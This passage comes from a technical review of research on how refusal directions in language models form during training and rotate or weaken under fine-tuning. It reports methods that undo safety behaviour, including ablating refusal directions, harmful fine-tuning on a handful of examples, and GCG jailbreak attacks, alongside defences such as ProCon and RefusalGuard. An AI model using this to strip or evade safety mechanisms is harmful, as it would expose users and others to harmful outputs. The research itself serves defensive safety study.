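Plotting each checkpoint's angle to the flag mean in training order shows only part of the drift. When the subspace rotates steadily through 81 degrees, the first and last checkpoints are both 40.5 degrees from the mean. The angle to the first checkpoint is a better measure in this case because it rises evenly from 0 to 81 degrees.

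*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) describes a fuller alternative for the layers of a single model. It treats the sequence of layer subspaces as a path on the Grassmannian, and measures the path's speed as the distance between neighbouring layers and its curvature from three layers at a time. It uses the final layer to set one dimension for all the subspaces, so that they are comparable. The same measurements would work on checkpoints. The steady rotation would have a constant speed of 9 degrees per checkpoint and no curvature, whereas the reordered one would start with a jump of 81 degrees and then keep reversing direction. Checkpoints are rarely saved at equal intervals, so each distance should be divided by the number of training steps it spans.

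## When safety directions appear, and whether later training reuses or splits them

A model has no refusal direction at the start of pretraining, so drift can be tracked only after one appears. Studies of real checkpoints examine when a working direction first appears and whether later training keeps, moves or splits it. The earliest detailed study of this kind covers grammar and word meaning rather than safety.

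### Linguistic subspaces during pretraining

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed nine kinds of linguistic information through the pretraining of BERT, an older language model that learns to fill in masked words. These included parts of speech, named entities, topic and sentiment. The researchers used 58 checkpoints from each of five training runs with different random seeds, half from the first 20,000 steps and half from later steps, up to 2 million. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe for each kind of information. A probe that distinguishes $c$ classes has $c$ weight vectors, which span a subspace, and they compared these subspaces by their principal angles.

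The probes' scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. In that period, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 5 to 20 degrees by the end of training. The part-of-speech probe reached 90% of its final score within about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training, but its subspace kept turning long afterwards.

The movement slowed more than these angles show, because the early checkpoints were about 700 steps apart on average and the later ones about 70,000. A late turn of 10 degrees therefore took roughly a hundred times as many steps as an early turn of 45 degrees. Some of the late movement may be noise, since two probes trained on the same checkpoint can have slightly different weights.

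Subspaces from different pretraining seeds were more than 80 degrees apart at the same step, which is close to the angle expected between unrelated subspaces. Averaging them across seeds would therefore make little sense. Subspaces from runs that shared their starting weights but used slightly different data were about 60 degrees apart. However, each kind of information was easiest to read at similar layers across seeds, so a layer number may carry over between separately pretrained models even when a direction doesn't.

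These numbers show that a subspace can keep changing long after a probe's score has leveled off. We can't apply them directly to refusal, because BERT doesn't chat or refuse requests.

### The first working refusal direction

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets searched five released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B for the first working refusal direction. The checkpoints are the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model, an intermediate checkpoint from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers), and the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint and layer, Labunets computed the difference-in-means direction with 60 harmful prompts, then ablated it and recorded how much the refusal rate fell.

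The base model refused few of the prompts, and ablating the direction made almost no difference. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all of them, and ablation reduced refusals in each, so a working direction was present by the end of SFT. That direction was already closely aligned with the final model's direction across layers. It was longer than the base model's direction, and its length stayed similar through the later stages.

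The close alignment is convincing, but it probably looks slightly closer than it is, because the estimates at every checkpoint use the same 60 prompts and so share sampling error. Labunets also tested each direction on the prompts used to estimate it, so the size of the ablation effect may not carry over to new prompts.

Ablating the direction removed substantially fewer refusals at the SFT checkpoint than at the three later ones. The direction barely rotated after SFT, but the model's refusals came to depend on it more, which measuring only the angle would have missed. It isn't clear which stage caused the change, because the checkpoints differ in training data, training length and objective.

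The timing also differs between model families. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a LessWrong post, reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, adding the chat model's refusal direction induced refusals, and ablating it nearly eliminated them. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

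The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, also refused about half of the requests before fine-tuning, but ablation didn't stop it from refusing. Many of its refusals were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The difference may be because LLaMA 1 was pretrained before ChatGPT's release, while the data for the two newer models may include ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that developers now filter pretraining data for safety and sometimes add instruction data, so a "base" model may already have had something close to safety training.

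The prompt format also affects whether a base model refuses. One comment reports that Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare user-and-assistant format, and all of them when the prompt included an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant. A failure to find a refusal direction in a base model could therefore be due to the prompt. Labunets also notes that the OLMo result doesn't rule out other refusal mechanisms in the base model.

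### Stable rank and the wording of refusals

Labunets also measured whether refusal occupied more directions at later checkpoints. Let each row of a matrix $\Delta H$ be the activation for one harmful prompt minus the average activation for harmless prompts. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are its singular values, its stable rank is

$$\operatorname{sr}(\Delta H) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

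The stable rank is 1 when every row lies along one line and $k$ when the rows spread equally over $k$ perpendicular directions. In the toy model, it is 1 when all harmful prompts are at (10, 0) and rises to 2 when half of them move to (7.1, 7.1) and half to (7.1, −7.1). It therefore detects the split that the angle between pooled averages missed.

For real harmful prompts in the final OLMo model, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3. It was similar at the checkpoints from SFT onward, so there was no sign that later training had split the direction.

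Labunets traces the low rank to the way refusals begin. Suppose that training makes the token $r$ more likely as the first token of a reply. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_v p_v w_v ,$$

where $w_v$ is the output vector for token $v$ and $p_v$ is its current probability. Training moves the activation against this gradient, towards $w_r$. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector.

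The variety of openings can be measured the same way, using a matrix with one row per training example and one column per token. Each row has a 1 in the column for the example's first token and 0 elsewhere. The matrix's stable rank is $1/f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the share of examples that begin with the most common first token. The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token, and 16 if refusals are split evenly among 16 first tokens.

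To test whether this variety affects the model, Labunets trained separate copies of OLMo to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens across each copy's refusals (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16). Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more first tokens, the stable rank of $\Delta H$ was higher, mostly in the middle and later layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed fewer refusals. In two runs that Labunets followed through training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with eight first tokens and 0.375 with sixteen.

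Since only the wording of the refusals varied, this is direct evidence that stable rank can be higher without a model having acquired new reasons to refuse. A rise between two checkpoints could come from a new set of refusal templates. The experiment used one small model, but its result is easier to interpret than a comparison of released checkpoints because the questions stayed fixed while the openings varied.

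The weaker effect of ablation suggests that the extra directions contribute to refusal, but Labunets removed only one direction at a time, so the result doesn't show that they act independently. A single mechanism that spreads its output over several directions would also be harder to remove with one vector. Stable rank doesn't resolve this either, because a layer can have a high stable rank and little influence on refusal.

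### What would show separate mechanisms

Better evidence for separate mechanisms comes from removing one direction and finding that another still causes refusals. Joad and colleagues found something like this when they ablated a direction estimated from safety refusals. Refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in categories such as incomplete questions and requests beyond the models' abilities. This suggests that some parts of refusal are separate, although a direction estimated from a mixture of categories suppressed refusal much more broadly, as described earlier.

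*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method and tests whether refusal directions identified at different stages still work at the end of training. In each of three final models, four to six of these directions, when added individually to activations on harmless prompts, reduced the share of prompts the model answered to below 80%. Two or three of them reduced it to below 10%. Seven or eight directions per model were also more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

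This shows that directions from earlier stages can survive further training and still induce refusal. But they could all act through the same downstream component, because adding a direction tests only whether it is enough to cause refusal. To show that two directions are independent, an experimenter would have to ablate each one alone, check that the other still produces refusals, and then ablate both. Repeating this at an earlier and a later checkpoint would show whether training had split a shared mechanism.

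### Sparse autoencoders and reused features

Training can also give a model a new refusal direction by combining old features in a new way. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help investigate this possibility. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

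The first step scores every feature, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up the corresponding columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to approximate $x$. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Python code or mathematical expressions.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on six base models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from pretraining text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The base-model SAEs therefore still described the chat models' activations fairly well.

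This could mean that the activations had hardly changed, so Galichin and colleagues also looked at the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Even there, the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. But the two models shared only 10% to 50% of the features active in either one. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features activate, and they call this feature drift.

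For refusal, they examined layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B. They ranked the SAE features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. They then used the top features from each list to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction:

| 64 features chosen from | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safety score after ablation | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
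|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 0.7 | under 5% |

The safety score, the share of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe, was 1.0 before ablation. Only five features appeared on both lists. The chat model's refusals therefore depend on directions already in the base model's dictionary, but mostly not on the ones that responded most strongly to harmful prompts there.

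The result is weaker evidence for reuse than it appears. The dictionary has far more features than the activation space has dimensions, so enough of them could probably reconstruct any direction, including a new one. The 64 features from the chat model account for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, even though the researchers gave them an advantage by selecting them with the same contrast that defines the direction. The base model also received its prompts in a different format, which may explain some of the difference between the lists.

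The experiment is also an example of the problem described earlier, that quite different directions can be about equally effective. The rebuilt direction is 59 degrees from the original, yet ablating it made the model about as unsafe as ablating the original did.

### High similarity can hide a change

Comparing whole activations can miss a change in the few features that matter. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, tool use and refusal of harmful requests. After each run, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.96 at all three layers examined. For the refusal run, the average was 0.98 at layer 22.

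The cosine between the SAE feature activations fell much further, to 0.71 at layer 22 after refusal training and 0.56 after inference training. Activations often share a large component across inputs, which can keep the raw cosine high. Suppose this component accounts for 96% of an activation's squared length and training replaces the rest with something perpendicular. The cosine between the old and new activations is still 0.96, even though everything specific to the prompt has changed.

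The SAE measure can instead overstate change. A feature is set to zero when its score is below a threshold, so a small change in the activation can turn it on or off. A large dictionary may also contain several similar features, and a slight rotation could shift activity from one to another with little change in meaning. The fall to 0.71 shows that the features changed, but showing that this affected refusal would require an intervention.

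Chopra also concludes that safety training disrupts more features in early layers than in late ones. For refusal training, Chopra counted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. However, the analysis selected the ten most frequently flipped features for each unusual direction of change, and there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The counts are ten times the number of directions, so they are weak evidence about how many features changed in total.

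### A fixed subspace can be used differently

Wang, Yang and colleagues found that subspaces for repetition and sycophancy moved more under SFT than under DPO. Checkpoints saved during training show that overlap with the original subspaces fell early in SFT but stayed high throughout DPO. Running DPO after SFT didn't return the subspaces to their original positions.

The reported angles also suggest that SFT replaced part of the subspace rather than turning all of it. In the two repetition runs, the mean angles after SFT were 28 and 26 degrees. If every direction had turned by the mean angle, the overlaps would have been 0.78 and 0.81. They were 0.69 and 0.71, so some directions must have moved much more than others.

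To measure how a model uses the subspace, the researchers define two further quantities. Occupancy is how much larger the squared length of an activation's projection onto the subspace is, on average, when the behaviour occurs than when it doesn't. Gain is how quickly the log-odds of the behaviour change as an experimenter pushes activations along the subspace. With $z$ for the coordinates in the subspace, $y=1$ when the behaviour occurs and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, they are

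$$G_{\text{occ}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|^2 \mid y=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\|z\|^2 \mid y=0\big], \qquad G_{\text{gain}} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\log\frac{P(y=1\mid\alpha)}{P(y=0\mid\alpha)} .$$

The evidence that DPO works by changing occupancy or gain is weaker than the evidence that it moves the subspace less. The difference in overlap was consistent, but the changes in occupancy and gain varied with the behaviour, the kind of activation measured and the estimator. Neither behaviour was refusal, so whether DPO preserves refusal subspaces in the same way remains to be tested.

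The OLMo checkpoints are the closest match for refusal, since their direction stayed nearly fixed after SFT while the effect of ablating it grew. Tsatsos found that harmful-request probes still worked about as well after the safety direction had rotated. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to record, at each checkpoint, the angle to the original direction, the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts onto it, and the change in refusals when they ablate it.

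## Refusal drift during fine-tuning and the loss of safety

Fine-tuning a finished assistant often rotates its refusal direction and makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. If the rotation causes the drop in refusals, developers could use the angle as a warning sign and keep models safe by preventing the direction from rotating. Experiments that restrain the direction during training support this idea. But experiments that compare different kinds of training have produced models with the same amount of rotation and attack success rates at opposite extremes.

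### Rotation during instruction tuning

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA for ten epochs (full passes over the data). The data combined 6,659 reasoning problems with 10,000 Alpaca examples and included no deliberate attacks. The refusal direction gradually turned away from its original orientation during training.

This happened in all three models, with the sharpest change in the first epoch. In the Llama models the rotation grew with depth, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers. Safety fell over the same period. The average ASR on six sets of prompts, two of plainly worded harmful requests and four of jailbreaks, rose from 6.1% to 61.2% in Llama-2. This ASR counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it can include harmless nonsense. But the average harmfulness score from a GPT-4o judge also rose, from 1.20 to 3.33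 on a scale of 1 to 5.

This correlation doesn't show that the rotation caused the damage, because almost any two quantities that change during training will appear related. Du and colleagues tested for a causal link by changing the training.

### A penalty on movement along the old direction

Their method, ProCon, uses the original direction $\hat r_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ as an anchor. Before training, they record how far each answer token's activation projects onto it. During training, they penalise any change in that projection:

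$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\big|\hat r_\ell^\top x_{\ell,j} - \hat r_\ell^\top x^{(0)}_{\ell,j}\big| .$$

Here $x_{\ell,j}$ is the current activation of answer token $j$, $x^{(0)}_{\ell,j}$ is its activation in the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A light penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) lowered ASR with little effect on reasoning accuracy. A strong penalty (1 or 2) lowered ASR further but also reduced the improvement in reasoning.

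Because the direction turned most at the start, the researchers also tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama models needed about four of these extra epochs and Qwen2 needed about sixteen. The table shows the average attack success rates (ASRs).

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
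| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Light penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.2% |
| Strong penalty at the start and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

All the penalised runs in the table had reasoning accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also kept the re-extracted directions closer to the originals, especially in deep layers. Applying it at every layer worked better than applying it only at the last layer, where the light version gave Llama-2 an ASR of 48.3%. Keeping a small penalty after the strong early phase changed ASR by only about three points in either direction, so most of the benefit came from the first epochs.

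The safety examples account for part of the improvement. In Llama-2, they lowered ASR to 35.3% without any penalty and to 12.9% with the strong early penalty. In Llama-3, adding them to the light penalty cut ASR from 62.7% to 12.5%. Du and colleagues don't report the Llama-3 figure for safety examples alone, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the best Llama-3 result.

A method can also preserve refusals without using the refusal direction. SWAT, which shifts early learning towards parts of the network that matter less for safety, gave Llama-3 an ASR of 31.4%, lower than either penalty achieved without safety examples.

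The penalty alone was also less effective against a deliberate attack. When the researchers added 100 examples of complying with harmful requests to Llama-2's training data, ordinary fine-tuning gave an ASR of 67.1%. The light penalty lowered it only to 56.0%, and the strong early penalty to 39.8%.

### Ten harmful examples

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri protect a subspace instead of a single direction. They extract a refusal cone from the original model and use its span, with basis $B$, as the anchor. They also fine-tune differently, with a technique called ReFT that freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its activations. If an edit changes $x$ to $\tilde x$, their method, RefusalGuard, adds the penalty

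$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|BB^\top(\tilde x - x)\big\|^2 ,$$

which discourages movement inside the subspace and leaves the edit free to move the activation in any other direction.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples for 1,000 steps without the penalty shrank the projection of harmful prompts onto the original subspace to 68% of its starting length and raised the attack success rate from 7% to 41%. The nuclear-norm drift score rose from 0 to 0.31, which corresponds to 46 degrees if all the principal angles are equal. Among the five layers examined, drift was largest at layer 16.

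They also measured the change that training would make to a harmful prompt's activation. The fraction of this change's length that lay inside the refusal subspace rose from 0.12 to 0.46. For a random change and a four-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space, the fraction would be about 0.03. The change therefore lay in the refusal subspace far more than chance would predict, although this is less surprising when the training examples reward compliance with harmful requests.

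Varying the strength of the penalty gives the best evidence that protecting the subspace helps:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Drift score | Relative projection length | ASR | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 7% | 0.749 |

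The training method is the same across these rows, so training length or general design can't explain the trend. The link between drift and ASR was also similar at different points in training. At a drift score of 0.07, ASR was 11% after 100 unconstrained steps and 10% after 400 constrained ones. But the projection length changed with the drift score in every row, so the experiment can't show whether the rotation or the weaker activation affected ASR.

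The study's main comparison makes the method look stronger. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the ten examples gave ASRs of 69% to 75% on three sets of harmful requests, whereas RefusalGuard gave 0.9% to 2.0%. The two methods differ in both the penalty and the kind of fine-tuning, so the row with $\lambda = 0$ is a fairer baseline. RefusalGuard's ASRs are also below the 7% that the checkpoint analysis gives for the original model, so the figures probably come from different tests.

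RefusalGuard also helped when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After LoRA fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had attack success rates of 33% to 38%. With RefusalGuard they were 4.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% instead of 79.2%. The difference in accuracy was larger after training on the ten harmful examples, when the model scored 67% on maths problems with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA.

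Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also argue that fine-tuning distorts the cone, because harmful prompts came to activate one of its four basis directions much more than the others. The case for distortion is weaker than the case for drift, because this measure depends on the choice of basis and the reported figures are inconsistent. If the largest of the four activation shares averages 0.53, their average entropy, a measure of evenness, can't exceed 1.21, but the study reports 1.25.

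*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar association in models trained to write code. Harmful fine-tuning rotated harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4 degrees, and a defence called SafeHold reduced this to 20.4 degrees. Across five models, the probability of opening with a refusal was 0.52 to 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning, 0.03 to 0.07 after it, and 0.34 to 0.77 after it with SafeHold. SafeHold also reinforces refusal sequences directly, so the smaller rotation may be a by-product of keeping the refusals.

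### Equal rotation, opposite outcomes

If the amount of rotation determined the loss of safety, models with equal rotation should be about equally unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran an experiment that allows this comparison. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in succession, with 5,000 examples each: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions.

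In some runs, they mixed the same 500 safety examples into every task, a technique called replay. Supervised replay trains the model to give the supplied answers, which are refusals of 350 harmful prompts and helpful replies to 150 benign ones. Distillation uses the same examples but trains the model to reproduce the original model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token. The loss combines the two signals:

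$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\text{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r\big).$$

Here CE is the usual prediction loss on the supplied answers $Y_r$, and MSE is the mean squared difference from the original logits $Z_r$. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training.

The researchers measured ASR on 240 harmful requests and over-refusal on 500 benign prompts from the OR-Bench test set. They extracted refusal directions with 112 prompts per class, at layer 16 in Mistral and layer 12 in Llama. The table averages the results over three task orders. Its last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when they ablated each model's own re-extracted direction.

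| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | ASR | Over-refusal | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% | −29% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% | 30% |
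| Llama, original | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% | 69% |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% | 65% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% | 6% |
| Llama, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% | 71% |
| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% | 54% |

On Mistral, plain fine-tuning and supervised replay turned the refusal direction by almost the same angle, 43 and 44 degrees, but their attack success rates (ASRs) were 69.6% and 1.0%. Distillation alone and the combined method also had similar angles, 13 and 16 degrees, with ASRs of 46.7% and 7.1%. Across the four kinds of training, the correlation between cosine and ASR is −0.08 on Mistral and −0.24 on Llama. Four points are too few for a precise correlation, but these pairs rule out a fixed relationship between angle and ASR.

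The length of the difference-in-means vector is no better an indicator of safety. On Mistral, it fell to 72% of its original value after plain fine-tuning and to 84% after supervised replay. Distillation hardly changed the length and left ASR near the original model's high level.

In the Llama runs, more rotation of the refusal direction did not always mean less safety. Supervised replay rotated it the most, by 34 degrees, but had the lowest ASR. Plain fine-tuning rotated it by 27 degrees and gave an ASR of 38.3%, while distillation rotated it by 6 degrees and gave 4.9%. A smaller study that compared only plain fine-tuning and distillation could have concluded that more rotation means less safety.

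Supervised replay also raised over-refusal on Mistral from 13.0% to 66.4%, so much of its low ASR may come from a general tendency to refuse.

Differences between seeds are much too small to explain these results. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds, the standard deviation of ASR was at most 2.5 points for any kind of training. The geometric evidence is narrower because it comes from one layer per model, and Du and colleagues found that rotation varied with depth.

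The sampling error in the cosines is also unknown. It could be estimated as in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which repeatedly resamples harmful and harmless prompts and compares the resulting refusal directions. Errors of a few degrees wouldn't make the results fit a fixed relationship between angle and ASR, since plain fine-tuning and supervised replay would need very different angles to match their ASRs.

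### Refusals that survive ablation

After supervised replay, Llama refused essentially all of the 60 harmful prompts in the ablation test. Ablating its re-extracted refusal direction removed 6% of those refusals, compared with 71% after distillation. The gap was just as clear when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds. In a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B-IT, ablation removed 15% of refusals after supervised replay and 59% after distillation.

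The direction in the replay-trained Llama still separated the harmful and harmless prompts used to extract it, but it now controlled very few refusals. The 34-degree angle is between this direction and one that controlled most refusals, so it doesn't show how far the refusal mechanism itself moved.

Refusal could now depend on another direction in the same layer, on a different layer, or on several directions that can each cause a refusal. The last possibility would fit *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, which found that directions from several training stages could still induce refusal in the final model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test doesn't distinguish these explanations, since they ablated one direction from one fixed layer.

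The Mistral figures need more caution. Ablation removed only 42% of refusals even in the original model, so this percentage had less room to fall after fine-tuning. The −29% after plain fine-tuning means ablation slightly increased refusals. The fine-tuned model refused only about nine of the 60 prompts, so the change amounts to two or three replies.

### Adversarial training and angles from separate runs

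*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li et al., 2026) tracks refusal during training meant to strengthen it. The study starts from the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 and compares SFT on ordinary conversations with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which adds a pool of 180 harmful test cases to the same conversations. During training, R2D2 updates the cases with GCG, an automated search for text that makes the current model comply, and trains the model to refuse them.

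Each run lasted 500 steps and used one seed. A fixed set of attacks measured attack success rate (ASR), and XSTest measured over-refusal. Each model's reference checkpoint is the first that gave stable refusals, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT.

| Checkpoint | R2D2: ASR | R2D2: over-refusal | SFT: ASR | SFT: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0% | 100.0% | 64.0% | 28.4% |
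| Step 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| Step 100 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| Step 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| Step 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The early R2D2 checkpoints weren't usable assistants. At step 50, the model refused every benign XSTest prompt and all 60 ordinary requests in a separate check. As it began to answer more benign requests, more of the attacks also succeeded. By step 500, newly generated GCG attacks had an ASR of 61.3%, compared with 25.0% for the fixed set. The researchers didn't generate new attacks for the SFT model, so its 57.8% ASR isn't directly comparable with the 61.3%.

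At step 500, the largest of three principal angles to the reference subspace was 42.6 degrees for R2D2 and 53.3 degrees for SFT. Lan and colleagues use this to argue against the idea that adversarial training makes a model robust by rotating its refusal subspace further. The same result is much weaker evidence against the idea that rotation harms safety, because SFT had both the larger angle and the higher attack success rate.

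The change over the SFT run is a better counterexample. ASR was 64.0% at the reference checkpoint, where the angle is zero by definition. By step 500, the subspace had turned by as much as 53 degrees, but ASR had fallen slightly.

Comparing angles across runs is unreliable because the runs have different reference checkpoints and their candidate directions come from separate sets of layers. The three-dimensional subspaces are also poorly determined. At every checkpoint, the leading singular vector accounted for at least 95% of the energy, leaving at most 5% for the other two combined. The Davis–Kahan bound allows such weak directions to rotate substantially, so the largest angle may come from one of them even if the leading direction has barely moved.

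### When the best direction changes layer

Lan and colleagues also reran their selection procedure at each checkpoint to find the best direction for controlling refusal. They scored each candidate by whether adding it moved safe prompts' activations towards those of harmful prompts, and whether ablating it did the reverse. Like Arditi and colleagues, they limited the KL divergence that ablation could cause in the output on safe prompts to 0.10.

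In the R2D2 run, the best direction came from layer 24 at the reference checkpoint, layer 23 at step 50 and layer 24 at step 100. At steps 250 and 500, it came from layer 0. In the SFT run, it had already moved to an early layer by step 50.

The number of important directions appeared to stay the same. Lan and colleagues stacked the difference-in-means vectors from all the candidate layers and tokens into a matrix, and calculated its effective rank as

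$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Like stable rank, this is 1 for a single direction and $k$ for $k$ equally strong ones. It stayed near 1.24 throughout both runs, so there was no sign that refusal had spread over more directions. But the researchers didn't rescale the vectors before stacking them. Vectors from later layers are usually longer and can dominate the result, so a new direction in an early layer might hardly register.

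The selection rule may have jumped to layer 0 because the better candidates no longer qualified, rather than because the refusal mechanism moved there. Directions in later layers could still distinguish harmful from safe prompts but were less usable under the KL limit. The best candidate's score fell from 1.84 at step 100 to 1.13 at step 250, and the part of the score that measures whether adding the direction moves prompts towards refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20.

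The ablation results support this more cautious reading. At step 500, removing the selected layer-0 direction lowered ASR from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised over-refusal from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing a three-dimensional subspace at the same layer raised over-refusal to 96.8%. Removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less, so the layer-0 direction isn't one. Because layer 0 precedes nearly all of the model's computation, ablating a direction there may disrupt how the model processes the prompt enough to trigger refusals.

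*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) gives a more practical example of why the layer matters, showing that an old refusal direction can remain useful at a new layer. The study extracted refusal directions from a Llama-2 chat model before and after fine-tuning on medical data, then built the original direction into the fine-tuned model's weights at the layer where extraction now located refusal. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 4% for GCG attacks but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% on one other test.

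### Why a penalty can work when the angle is a poor guide

The successful penalties and the replay results are compatible, because the penalties act on the projection onto the old direction, not on rotation. If training moves the harmful average in the toy model from (10, 0) to (10, 5.8), the re-estimated direction turns by 30 degrees, but the projection onto the old direction is still 10, so the penalty is zero. If the harmful average instead moves to (4, 0), the angle is zero but the penalty is large. A constant shift along the direction also incurs a penalty without changing the angle.

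ProCon and RefusalGuard therefore protect how strongly text activates the original subspace. Both also reduced rotation, probably because training tends to change several aspects of the activations together. Their success is good evidence that protecting this region of activation space helps preserve refusals, but it doesn't show that the angle of rotation measures danger.

The benefit might not be specific to refusal, since any penalty on activation changes could slow the loss of safety by keeping the fine-tuned model closer to the original. To test this, researchers could apply the same penalty to random subspaces, adjusting its strength so that it restricts the activations equally. Neither study reports such a control.

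Guo and colleagues suggest that a model can stop refusing even while its refusal signal remains. They traced how strongly each layer's activations favoured refusal words and compliance words. After benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. Swapping late-layer activations between the original and fine-tuned models showed that the final layer's state controlled whether the model refused. If this explanation is right, a penalty could help by limiting the growth of the compliance signal, even if the refusal direction was never damaged.

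How to interpret rotation of the refusal direction also depends on the training data. Plain fine-tuning contains no examples that would rebuild lost refusals, so a change in the refusal subspace is more likely to be harmful. In all 12 of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's main plain runs (six task orders on each of two models), ASR ended above its original level. Supervised replay teaches new refusals during fine-tuning, and the refusal direction can rotate as the model learns them. It is therefore reasonable to test further when the angle is large after plain fine-tuning, but the angle can't show whether the model became more or less safe.

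### How safe was the original model?

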